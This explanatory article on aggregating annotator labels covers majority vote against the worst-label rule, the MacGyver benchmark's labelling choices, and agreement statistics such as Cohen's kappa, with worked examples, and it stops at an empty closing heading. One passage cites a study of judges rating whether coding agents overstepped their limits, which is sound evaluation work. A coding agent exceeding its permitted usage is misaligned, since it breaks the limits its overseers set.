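# Choosing gold labels when annotators disagree: majority vote or the worst label

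## What is a gold label, and why do annotators disagree about it?

A gold label is the single label that the builders of a benchmark treat as correct for an item. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as questions, images or written solutions to a problem, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. In many benchmarks, researchers count how often a model's output matches the gold label. In others, the item is an answer that a model wrote, the gold label is a verdict on that answer, and the model's score is the share of its answers that received a good verdict. In both designs, a wrong gold label gives the model undeserved credit or denies it deserved credit.

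Gold labels have traditionally come from annotators, the people who label items for a dataset. They may be specialists, students, or crowd workers hired by the task through an online platform. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, and divided the work into four stages. First, the dataset's builders write guidelines that define the labels. Second, they recruit and train annotators and collect the labels. Third, they check the quality of the labels, often with a figure such as Cohen's kappa, which measures the agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. Finally, they either try to improve the labels or settle on the final ones.

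Any annotator can make a mistake, so dataset builders often ask several people to label the same item. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists well-known datasets labeled this way, including the image collection ImageNet and MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. If three annotators each label 80% of items correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority label is correct about 90% of the time.

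A scoring program needs one label per item, but three annotators may have given the same item two different labels. Three of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but said they still needed a single gold label for the next step of their work.

### True labels and aggregation rules

The true label is the label an item deserves under the written definitions, whether or not anyone gave it. For example, *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of everyday problems that call for unusual uses of ordinary objects. It defines a solution as efficient if it has no unnecessary steps and a way of solving the problem with less labour or fewer steps is unlikely to exist. Under that definition, a five-step solution to a problem that can be solved in three steps is inefficient, even if every annotator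 calls it efficient.

So a gold label can be wrong, and a fair number are wrong in widely used datasets. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collected published estimates of the share of wrong labels: 5.8% in ImageNet, 6.1% in the test portion of a standard dataset for recognising names in text, and 23.9% in TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, places and organisations.

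An aggregation rule turns several annotators' labels into one gold label. Majority vote takes the label that most annotators chose. The worst-label rule takes the least favourable label that any annotator chose, so a single "inefficient" makes the gold label "inefficient". Builders can instead use adjudication, in which the annotators discuss the item or a more expert person decides.

Majority vote seems to be the usual choice, judging from published papers. Klie and colleagues surveyed papers that introduced text datasets. Among those that combined several labels into one, about 34% used majority vote, 14% had a skilled person decide, and 46% did not clearly report a method. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published from 2018 to 2025, and found that adjudication was still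 among the details often left out.

Recent projects use different methods to choose gold labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) describes a plain majority vote among three annotators for a benchmark of harmful election posts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure with more steps, in which expert raters label the items and a senior expert settles disagreements. Cases that need escalation go to a larger group of experts, with a majority vote if they cannot agree.

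The rule for choosing a gold label is sometimes an accident. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) traces the labels of a benchmark in six languages, where two annotators labelled each prompt and a third pass was supposed to help with disagreements. When the two disagreed and the third pass did not happen, the software kept the first annotator's label in 98.7% of cases. This affected 10.6% of all prompts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones, and the released labels do not show it. Tie-breaking can affect an even larger share of labels. In a corpus that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two experts judged each item and disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a "majority" label would depend on the tie-breaking convention for about half the corpus.

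### Misses, false alarms and a running example

Suppose annotators judge whether solutions to practical problems are efficient. Each solution is in fact either efficient or inefficient, and an annotator can mistake either kind for the other.

| True label | Annotator says "efficient" | Annotator says "inefficient" |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Correct | False alarm |
| Inefficient | Miss | Correct |

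A miss is a favourable label on an item that deserves the unfavourable one, and a false alarm is the reverse. Both terms also apply to gold labels, since an aggregation rule can produce either error.

In the running example, each annotator misses half of the inefficient solutions (a miss rate of 0.5) and wrongly faults 1 in 20 of the efficient ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.05). These rates are invented, but the pattern of many misses and few false alarms does occur in practice. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a miss rate of 0.56 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. These figures lend the example only some plausibility, because checking an AI system's ratings is a different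 task from judging a solution.

The miss rate is the share of truly inefficient solutions that an annotator misses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truly efficient ones that the annotator wrongly faults. The number of errors therefore also depends on the prevalence, which is the share of items that truly deserve the unfavourable label. In 100 solutions with a prevalence of 20%, one annotator from the example will on average miss 10 of the 20 inefficient solutions and wrongly fault 4 of the 80 efficient ones, for 14 errors in all. At a prevalence of 60%, an annotator with the same two rates will on average miss 30 of the 60 inefficient solutions and wrongly fault 2 of the 40 efficient ones, for 32 errors.

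If two of three annotators label a solution "efficient" and the third labels it "inefficient", majority vote makes the gold label "efficient" and the worst-label rule makes it "inefficient". Majority vote produces a miss if the solution is truly inefficient, and the worst-label rule produces a false alarm if the solution is truly efficient.

With three annotators and two possible labels, majority vote and the worst-label rule give different results only when one annotator votes "inefficient" and the other two vote "efficient". The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the lone annotator made a mistake or noticed something the other two missed.

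### Three sources of disagreement

A split vote is a sign that the gold label may be wrong. In a study of German hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a specialist relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd workers' labels. The specialist agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items overall, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. How a builder should handle a split depends on whether the annotators disagreed because of carelessness, missing knowledge or real differences of judgement.

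Carelessness covers slips by annotators who could have given the right label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true on one occasion and false on another. The annotator's knowledge hasn't changed, so the likely cause is tiredness or distraction, and a second look would probably correct the mistake. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators contradict their own earlier labels around 25% of the time across four language tasks, although some of those contradictions must come from real uncertainty about borderline items. Majority vote handles occasional slips well because two other annotators are unlikely to slip on the same item.

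An annotator who lacks the knowledge an item requires gives the wrong label even when paying attention, and will give it again if asked. In another illustration from Chew and colleagues, an annotator without medical expertise rejects a true claim about vitamin D and broken bones both times it comes up. Majority vote can fail badly on errors like this. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, describe a case with one highly accurate worker and two inaccurate workers who are consistent with each other. More often than not, the majority label will be the one the two inaccurate workers chose. People who lack the same knowledge tend to mislabel the same items, so extra votes add little information.

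A builder may see only that agreement is low and have to guess which of these two causes explains it. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports on linguistics students who marked evaluative language in texts that included TED talks. The explanations offered for their low agreement include problems of care (fatigue and lack of interest) and of knowledge (weak English and trouble understanding a talk's topic).

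Careful, well-informed annotators still disagree about some items because their judgements differ. For example, one annotator finds the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another does not, and both keep their labels after rereading it. Such an item may have no single true label for either majority vote or the worst-label rule to recover.

Researchers can partly separate these differences from mistakes by asking annotators to look again. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They confirmed 1,712 of their own 1,933 pairs of label and reason, leaving about 11% unconfirmed. After the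 researchers removed every label that its own annotator no longer supported, the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, so the dataset had contained both mistakes and defensible differences. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reports a similar exercise in which many apparent disagreements were resolved on review and most of the remaining ones were subjective.

Disagreement also depends on the item. Chew and colleagues model an annotator's label as the true label plus an error, and split that error into parts due to the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. When they fitted a version of this model to the sentence pairs of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, mistakes varied most between items, less between annotators and least between labelling rounds. But they counted any departure from the consensus label as a mistake,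 so they would have treated an error shared by most annotators as correct. Some items are hard because the guidelines are vague or because the item leaves out necessary information, which Harvey and colleagues list as separate causes. Fixing these problems requires rewriting the guidelines or repairing the data, whichever way the votes are counted.

The choice between majority vote and the worst label depends mainly on whether annotators disagree because some of them lack knowledge, since a lone objector is most likely to be right in that case. One problem in the benchmark of Tian and colleagues is to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room that has no microwave. One solution wraps the pizza in foil and warms it with steam from a kettle. A shorter one wraps it in foil and runs an iron over it. The steam solution looks workable, so an annotator has no reason to mark it down as inefficient unless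 they think of the iron. Missing knowledge makes the labels more favourable here, and a vote of two to one may only show that two annotators did not think of the iron.

There is some evidence of the same tendency in a quite different task. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowd workers' and experts' ratings of supportive messages. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 components of empathy. The paper suggests that people without training in the theory gave the writers the benefit of the doubt, though it did not test that explanation directly.

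Missing knowledge can also make annotators too harsh. An annotator who does not realise that foil keeps the iron off the food might reject the ironing solution as unsafe, and the worst-label rule would make that mistaken objection the gold label. The rule works only when ignorance mostly leads annotators to approve and they seldom object without a good reason, which is why the running example assumes a miss rate of 0.5 but a false-alarm rate of only 0.05.

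## Why did the MacGyver benchmark take the worst label?

The hotel pizza problem comes from MacGyver, a benchmark in which Tian and colleagues used the worst-label rule for some of the gold labels. Their reason was that annotators who did not know a better solution could overrate a mediocre one, as in the pizza example. This is a good reason to distrust favourable judgements of efficiency. It is a weaker reason to distrust favourable judgements of whether a solution works at all, which the rule also covers as they describe it. Tian and colleagues published no test of whether the rule improved the labels.

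### How the benchmark works

MacGyver's 1,683 short problems target functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in terms of its usual purpose. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, wrote the problems in three rounds. One problem asks how to get cookies out of a tall jar that is too narrow for a hand. In the first round, kitchen tongs could reach them. In the second, GPT-4 made the tongs slightly shorter than the jar, and in the third it added distracting objects such as napkins.

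Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked each problem. Tian and colleagues had recruited 160 workers through qualification tasks and paid them more than $18 an hour. From the workers' judgements, the team classed 1,306 problems as solvable with the objects listed and 377 as unsolvable. About 82% of the solvable problems required using some object in an unconventional way.

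The workers also judged GPT-4's answer to each problem. For solvable problems, they labelled the answer as feasible and efficient, feasible but inefficient, infeasible, or wrongly calling the problem unsolvable. For unsolvable problems, they judged whether GPT-4 had called them unsolvable and given the right reason.

The average kappa was 0.71, which Tian and colleagues regard as strong agreement. They noticed that workers disagreed more often about whether a solution was efficient than about other questions, though they give no separate figure. They examined these disagreements and attributed them partly to annotators not knowing the most efficient solution.

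In response, the MacGyver benchmark took the worst label for generated solutions to solvable problems and kept majority vote for everything else, including answers to unsolvable problems.

This rule does not clearly cover cases where workers disagreed about whether a problem was solvable. Workers decided this first, and those who judged the problem unsolvable then saw a different set of options, which did not include "efficient" or "inefficient". The average kappa for solvability was 0.67, so workers must sometimes have disagreed. Tian and colleagues do not explain how they counted a worker's verdict on an answer when only that worker judged the problem unsolvable. If they counted it as the worst label, one worker's mistake about the problem would have caused a good solution to be labeled bad.

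A single worker's objection was also enough to reject a problem or a drafted answer. The project dropped about 7% of problems because at least one worker found them ambiguous or contradictory. Every problem in the dataset has a gold answer, either a worked solution or an explanation of why none exists. GPT-4 drafted these answers too, but a draft became the gold answer only if all three workers judged it valid. Otherwise, a person wrote a new one.

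With only two possible verdicts, requiring unanimity is the same as taking the worst label. But a false alarm does much less harm to a gold answer than to a score. If one worker unfairly rejects a draft, the builders pay someone to write a replacement, so the dataset still gets a usable answer. No later step corrects GPT-4's score when it falls because one worker unfairly faulted an answer.

### Why is "efficient" hard to certify?

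An annotator can check part of the definition of "efficient" by looking for unnecessary steps in the solution. But the definition also requires that a shorter solution be unlikely to exist, which depends on solutions the annotator has not seen. Finding one shorter solution that works proves the original inefficient, but the annotator could only prove it efficient by ruling out every shorter way of using the available objects.

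The workers' instructions use a well-known puzzle to illustrate the difficulty. The task is to use thumbtacks, matches and a paper box to fix a candle to a wall so that no wax drips onto the table below. One solution is to stick the candle to the wall with melted wax and put the box on the table to catch the drips. This works, but the instructions classify it as inefficient because there is a shorter solution, which is to pin the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. The instructions showed workers both solutions, but in the real task they saw only GPT-4's and had to think of any better one themselves.

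The interface encouraged workers to look for a better solution. Before they saw GPT-4's solution, they were asked whether an efficient solution would need an object to serve an unusual purpose. They could also earn a $0.50 bonus for explaining how their own most efficient solution used objects in that way. A worker who had already thought of a better solution would have had good reason to call GPT-4's inefficient.

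But a worker can also object because of a shorter solution that does not work. GPT-4 added constraints to block the obvious solution. In the cookie problem, a worker who forgets that the tongs are too short will think the tongs solve the problem in one step, and may mark down a longer solution that is the best available. The worst-label rule would make that mistaken label the gold label. So the design of the problems makes misses likely, because good solutions are hard to find, but it also creates opportunities for false alarms.

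The gold answers do not settle such cases, because a gold answer to a solvable problem has to be feasible but not necessarily the most efficient solution. A GPT-4 solution that is longer than the gold answer is probably inefficient, but even when it is shorter or equally long, a still shorter solution may exist.

### Did the rule make the labels more accurate?

Tian and colleagues write that they found the change "leads to a more accurate set of labels", but they report no measurement to support this. They do not compare the two sets of labels with a trusted reference or report how many labels the rule changed. Their explanation makes an improvement likely for efficiency, but its size depends on how often lone objectors were right, which they also do not report.

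Tian and colleagues could have partly checked whether lone objectors were right, because their data release includes additional human solutions to the solvable problems. If two workers called a GPT-4 solution efficient and one called it inefficient, a shorter human solution that works would show that the objector was right. This check could confirm many objections but could not refute any, since a shorter solution may exist that no participant thought of. For the remaining objections, a researcher could ask the objector to write down the better solution and have other people check that it works.

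Outsiders probably cannot relabel the answers by majority vote, because the release does not seem to include individual votes. Its description mentions about 4,700 additional answer-annotation pairs, graded from completely wrong to perfect, but no separate votes. The number of pairs also looks too small to include individual votes. In the published comparison of people and models, six models gave one answer to each of 323 problems, GPT-4 gave about six per problem, and the human participants together also gave about six per problem. That makes roughly 5,800 answers, and three votes on each would come to more than 17,000.

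### Does the same reason apply to infeasible solutions?

Taken literally, the rule covers every label for a generated solution to a solvable problem, so one vote for "infeasible" would outweigh two votes for "efficient". An annotator can judge whether the steps would work without knowing any alternative, so not knowing a better solution cannot explain this kind of disagreement.

Another reason to trust a lone objector is that a solution is infeasible if even one step fails, and the other two workers may have overlooked that step. Tian and colleagues examined 200 of the GPT-4 solutions that workers had marked infeasible. About 17% of the errors they found involved unavailable tools, and almost 10% involved ignoring a constraint. Anyone can confirm such errors by rereading the problem, so a worker who points one out is almost certainly right.

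The most common type of error, at 42%, was using a tool in a physically impossible or unsuitable way, such as stapling tape onto broken glass. Annotators need to know how objects and materials behave to recognise these errors, and those who don't may be too harsh, as with the ironed pizza. In another MacGyver problem, the task is to rid flowers of aphids, and garlic is among the available objects. GPT-4 suggested soaking crushed garlic in water to repel the aphids, while a human participant had no idea how to repel them. An annotator who knew as little about gardening might well call the garlic solution infeasible.

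Functional fixedness adds to this risk. It can keep an annotator from thinking of a clever solution, so they fail to notice that the proposed one is inefficient. It can also make an unusual use of an object look absurd, so they label a workable solution infeasible. Tian and colleagues did not report how many of the 200 solutions turned out to be workable after all, which would have given an estimate of how often this second error occurred.

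The first version of their paper contains a narrower rule that fits their reasoning better. When Tian and colleagues compared people with models on 188 problems, they switched to the worst label only if all the annotators agreed that a solution worked, whether efficiently or inefficiently. Under this rule, two votes for "efficient" and one for "mostly wrong" would leave the solution efficient, whereas the broader rule would make it wrong. Their 2024 conference paper leaves this condition out of its description of the evaluation.

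A builder can also ask about feasibility and efficiency separately from the start. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) describes a language-model judge that is told to ignore efficiency when scoring MacGyver answers for feasibility, then scores efficiency in a second pass. If human annotators also answered the two questions separately, a builder could take the worst label for efficiency and the majority label for feasibility.

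### GPT-4's scores and the comparison with people

With Tian and colleagues' gold labels, 18.9% of GPT-4's answers to the solvable problems were efficient, 42.5% were feasible but inefficient, 37.5% were infeasible, and 1.1% wrongly declared the problem unsolvable. These results are for a 2023 model and depend on the labelling rule. If the rule worked as described, a solution counted as efficient only if no worker gave it a lower label, and one infeasible vote was enough to label it infeasible. Majority vote on the same labels could then have raised the 18.9% but not lowered it.

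The rule matters even more for the comparison between GPT-4 and people, because the differences are small. Tian and colleagues recruited 252 participants in the UK to solve problems from a sample of 323, and Mechanical Turk workers rated the participants' answers alongside the models'. A randomly chosen human answer was an efficient solution 27.6% of the time, against 24.8% for GPT-4. If less efficient solutions and correctly identified unsolvable problems are also counted, people were right 65.1% of the time and GPT-4 62.4%.

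It is unclear whether the same rule applied to human and machine answers. In an appendix, Tian and colleagues say three workers annotated each "machine-generated or human-written answer", but they restrict the worst-label rule to "generated solutions". Read literally, this means majority vote decided the labels for human answers, so one annotator's objection could lower the label of GPT-4's solution but not a person's. If so, part of the human lead might come from the labelling.

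I think the word "generated" is more likely a leftover from an earlier draft.

In the first version of the paper, this passage covered only GPT-4's answers, and a later version added the mention of human-written answers. The narrower rule in the first version also did not distinguish between human and machine answers. If both groups were treated the same way, the worst-label rule would have lowered both groups' scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

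### A later study with much lower agreement

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) also collected human judgments of solutions to MacGyver problems, using them to test a system in which several language-model judges discuss an answer before giving a verdict. Five students each judged the same kind of material as the Mechanical Turk workers had, but they agreed far less. The two projects differed in several ways that could affect agreement.

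| | Tian and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Three paid workers per answer, from a qualified pool of 160 | Five unpaid undergraduates |
| Solutions | GPT-4's answers to the whole benchmark, and later answers from people and other models | 50 solutions from three models of varying ability |
| Labels for solutions | Efficient, inefficient or infeasible | Yes or no for feasible, safe and effective |
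| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 on average | 0.11 to 0.35 between pairs of students |
| Aggregation rule | Worst label for generated solutions to solvable problems, otherwise majority vote | Majority vote |

The average kappa over the ten pairs of students is about 0.23. This does not show that the figure of 0.71 was wrong, because the students answered different questions about different solutions. The kappas are also low partly because some of the answers were lopsided. The majority judged 90% of the solutions safe, and kappa tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same label.

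The instructions may also have influenced the students' votes. Tan and colleagues told them to expect about 50% of solutions to be feasible, 80–90% safe and 30–40% effective. The majority vote labeled 52% feasible, 90% safe and 22% effective. They also told the students to imagine a well-trained person carrying out the solution, and not to reject a solution just because it sounded complicated or weird. This guards against the false alarms that functional fixedness can cause, but it may also have made some students too lenient.

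Tan and colleagues treated the majority verdict of the five students as the ground truth. Individual students matched it on 80% to 85% of the verdicts, which somewhat overstates their accuracy because each student's own vote counted towards the majority. Under the worst-label rule, any unfavourable vote a student cast in the other 15% to 20% would have decided the label, whether the student had noticed a real flaw or made a mistake.

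The study cannot show which of these was more common, because its only reference is the students' own votes. It also does not test the explanation that led Tian and colleagues to use the worst label. The students' instructions define an effective solution as one that fully resolves the problem, so a solution with needless steps could still count as effective. None of the three questions required a student to consider whether a shorter solution existed.

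## What does an agreement figure such as Cohen's kappa tell a benchmark builder?

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two annotators agree than they would by chance, given how often each uses each label. Builders often report it, or a similar statistic, as evidence that their labels are good, as Tian and colleagues did with MacGyver's average of 0.71. A high kappa shows that the annotators apply the labels consistently, but consistent labels can still be wrong. A builder also cannot use kappa to decide between the majority's label and the worst one, because very different patterns of error produce the same figure.

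### How to calculate kappa

Suppose annotators A and B judge the same 100 solutions.

| | B: "efficient" | B: "inefficient" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "efficient" | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| A: "inefficient" | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 75 solutions, so the observed agreement is 0.75. The chance agreement is how often they would agree if their labels were unrelated. A says "efficient" 55% of the time and B 50% of the time, so both would say "efficient" about 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the time and "inefficient" about 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225 of the time. These add up to a chance agreement of 0.50.

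Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, so the annotators achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. Chance is a baseline calculated from how often each annotator used each label, and it does not imply that anyone guessed.

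### Why kappa falls when one label is rare

Now suppose that both annotators call 85 solutions efficient and 5 inefficient, and that each calls another 5 inefficient that the other calls efficient. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) works through this case. Observed agreement rises to 0.90, but each annotator now labels 90% of the solutions efficient, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is lower than in the first table.

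Statisticians call this a paradox and have proposed measures that avoid it. One such measure, Gwet's AC1, uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one label dominates, and gives 0.88 for the same table. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another, the B-statistic, which also gives 0.88.

For a builder who cares about the rare label, the low kappa is a useful warning. The worst-label rule would give 15 solutions the gold label "inefficient", because at least one annotator chose it for each of them. A rule that required both votes would give it to only 5. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the annotators agree that 90 items deserve the common label and never agree that an item deserves the rare one. Kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89. The table gives no evidence that these annotators can recognise the rare cases, though a reader who saw only the AC1 might conclude that they can.

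A simple remedy is to report agreement on each label separately. In the table with 85, 5, 5 and 5, the two annotators gave 180 "efficient" labels in total, and the other annotator agreed with 170 of them, or 94%. They gave 20 "inefficient" labels, of which the other annotator agreed with only 10, or 50%.

The problem is common in recent work with model judges because the failures that researchers look for tend to be rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares judges with human annotators on whether coding agents overstepped their limits. One judge's kappa ranged from 0.85 on one measure to −0.02 on another. The paper attributes the lowest figures to the rarity of violations, but it also reports that the disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, where judges may miscount an agent's total usage. Some of the low figures could therefore reflect real errors by the judges. A judge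 that missed every violation by always answering "no violation" would have a kappa of 0, however high its raw agreement.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes a similar gap among three judges that annotated treatment recommendations. Their kappas averaged only 0.118. In one category they agreed on a high percentage of items, but mostly because nearly all the items had the same label.

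### More annotators, ordered labels and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. With three or more, a builder can calculate it for every pair and average the results, or use Fleiss's kappa. Fleiss's kappa scores each item by the share of annotator pairs that gave it the same label. Three annotators form three pairs, so a unanimous item scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. The observed agreement is the average of these scores, and the chance agreement comes from how often the whole group used each label. Fleiss's kappa allows different people to label different items, but every item needs the same number of labels.

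Suppose three annotators judge 100 solutions and their votes fall as follows.

| Votes for "inefficient" | Solutions | Majority vote | Worst-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 60 | Efficient | Efficient |
| 1 of 3 | 20 | Efficient | Inefficient |
| 2 of 3 | 10 | Inefficient | Inefficient |
| 3 of 3 | 10 | Inefficient | Inefficient |

The observed agreement is 0.80, the chance agreement is about 0.64, and Fleiss's kappa is about 0.44. Majority vote and the worst-label rule give different gold labels for the 20 solutions with a lone objector. If 10 solutions had one objector and 20 had two, kappa would be only slightly higher, at about 0.49, but the gold labels would differ for only 10 solutions. A benchmark builder can therefore find out how much the choice of rule matters by counting the splits in each direction, but not from kappa.

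A single agreement figure for a group can also hide large differences between pairs of annotators. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted part of the user's last message in medical conversations and had language models reply. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, then judged whether 50 of the replies dealt appropriately with the missing information. Fleiss's kappa for the three was 0.64, but Cohen's kappa was 0.88 between Afrasyab and one clinician, 0.59 between Afrasyab and the other, and 0.47 between the two clinicians.

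Some labels have an order, such as efficient, inefficient and infeasible. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "efficient" and "infeasible" the same as one between "efficient" and "inefficient". Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. A two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step one with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports the linear version for this reason.

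Weighted kappa can be high even when many labels differ, because it gives little weight to small disagreements. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares a judge's scores on a five-level scale with the combined scores of five experts. The two matched exactly on 66.7% of items and were within one level on 98.5%, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84. If a builder applied the worst-label rule by taking the lower of the two scores, the gold label would still differ from one of them on a third of the items.

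Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, with ordered or unordered labels, and with missing labels. This makes it convenient for crowdsourced data, where few people label every item. Alpha equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). The calculation excludes items with only one label because there is no second label to compare. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* reports weighted kappa for pairs of experts and alpha for the experts as a group.

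When two annotators label everything, alpha and Cohen's kappa are often close but not equivalent, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, treats them as equivalent. Alpha calculates chance agreement from the annotators' pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rates, so the figures differ when one annotator is much stricter than the other.

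When there are more than two categories, an overall figure can hide a category on which annotators agree poorly. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which extends Fleiss's kappa to items that can belong to several categories, recommends checking each category's contribution. A separate kappa for efficiency would have been useful for MacGyver, since workers disagreed most about efficiency.

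### How high should kappa be?

The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Landis and Koch's description | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60 and up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40 and up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20 and up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 to 0.20 |
| Poor | Negative |

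Landis and Koch used these descriptions to discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified the same patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that a dataset becomes fit for a purpose when its kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.61.

The same agreement figure can be interpreted differently under other conventions. MacGyver's 0.71 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but a common convention for Krippendorff's alpha would allow only tentative conclusions from a figure between 0.667 and 0.80. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement but notes that many texts argue for at least 0.80.

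Sampling error makes the bands even less precise than they look. In the first example above, kappa was 0.50 on 100 solutions. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.33 to 0.67, which spans "fair" to "substantial". James recommends reporting such intervals.

The level of agreement a builder needs also depends on what the labels are for, as the University of York's statistics page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out. A builder who wants to compare two models that differ by three percentage points needs more reliable labels than one who wants to know whether a model is right more than half the time. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas between LLM judges and human experts of 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, with a median of 0.78. Those figures come from different tasks and mixes of labels, so they give only a rough idea of what is normal.

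### Can annotators agree and still be wrong?

In the running example, each annotator misses half of the inefficient solutions and wrongly faults 1 in 20 of the efficient ones. If half of the solutions are inefficient, each annotator mislabels 27.5% of all solutions.

If the annotators make their mistakes independently, two of them agree on about 70% of the solutions. Each says "inefficient" 27.5% of the time, so chance agreement is about 60%, and kappa is about 0.25.

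Now suppose that all annotators miss the same inefficient solutions, perhaps because none of them knows the better method, while their false alarms stay independent. Any two annotators now agree on every inefficient solution, because they either both recognise it or both miss it. Overall agreement rises to about 95%, and kappa rises from "fair" to "almost perfect", at about 0.88, only because the annotators now miss the same solutions. Each annotator is still wrong about 27.5% of the solutions.

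| Two annotators | Share each gets wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, independent mistakes | 27.5% | 0.25 |
| Running example, same misses | 27.5% | 0.88 |
| Miss rate 0.05 and false-alarm rate 0.5, independent mistakes | 27.5% | 0.25 |
| Both error rates 0.1, only 5% of solutions inefficient, independent mistakes | 10% | 0.25 |

The third row swaps the two error rates, so the annotators are harsh instead of lenient. Kappa stays the same because it doesn't depend on which label is the favourable one. But a lone vote for "inefficient" is usually right in the first row and almost always wrong in the third, so the worst-label rule would work well for the first group and very badly for the third. In the second row, no way of counting votes can recover an inefficient solution that everyone called efficient. A builder who knew only kappa could not tell the first row from the third,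 and would probably think the second group produced the best labels.

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) conclude that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good gold labels. In one project they cite, several annotators marking names in text missed the same hard-to-recognise names, so they agreed on wrong labels more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

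Afrasyab found signs of the same problem among model judges. Four judges from different companies had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.65. All four called the same 31 of the 50 replies appropriate, but the stricter of the two independent clinicians accepted only 74% of those 31. Across the four judges' disagreements with this clinician, the judge was more lenient in 54 verdicts and stricter in 7. Against the other clinician, the counts were 30 and 19. With only 50 replies and two clinicians who often disagreed with each other, the study is too small to establish how lenient the judges were, but it shows that judges can agree with one another and still share a bias.

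A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges choose the better of two answers, with each pair presented in both orders. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for consistency across repeated runs, but it was consistently biased towards one position. Its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

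More elaborate statistics do not solve this problem if they use only the judge's own verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that an error a judge repeats throughout a response looks the same as a real difference between that response and others. Telling the two apart requires correct labels from an outside source.

Many researchers instead compare a judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a human baseline of 0.801, then adds the judge to a group of three humans and checks whether its kappas stand out from theirs. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judges' agreement with the experts fell within the range of the experts' agreement with each other on all three scores. This is reasonable evidence that a judge can replace one of the humans. But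 when the humans all miss the same thing, a judge that catches it gets a lower agreement score. In the second row of the table, the annotators have a kappa of 0.88 with each other, but a judge that labelled every solution correctly would have a kappa of only 0.45 with each of them.

### What to report beside kappa

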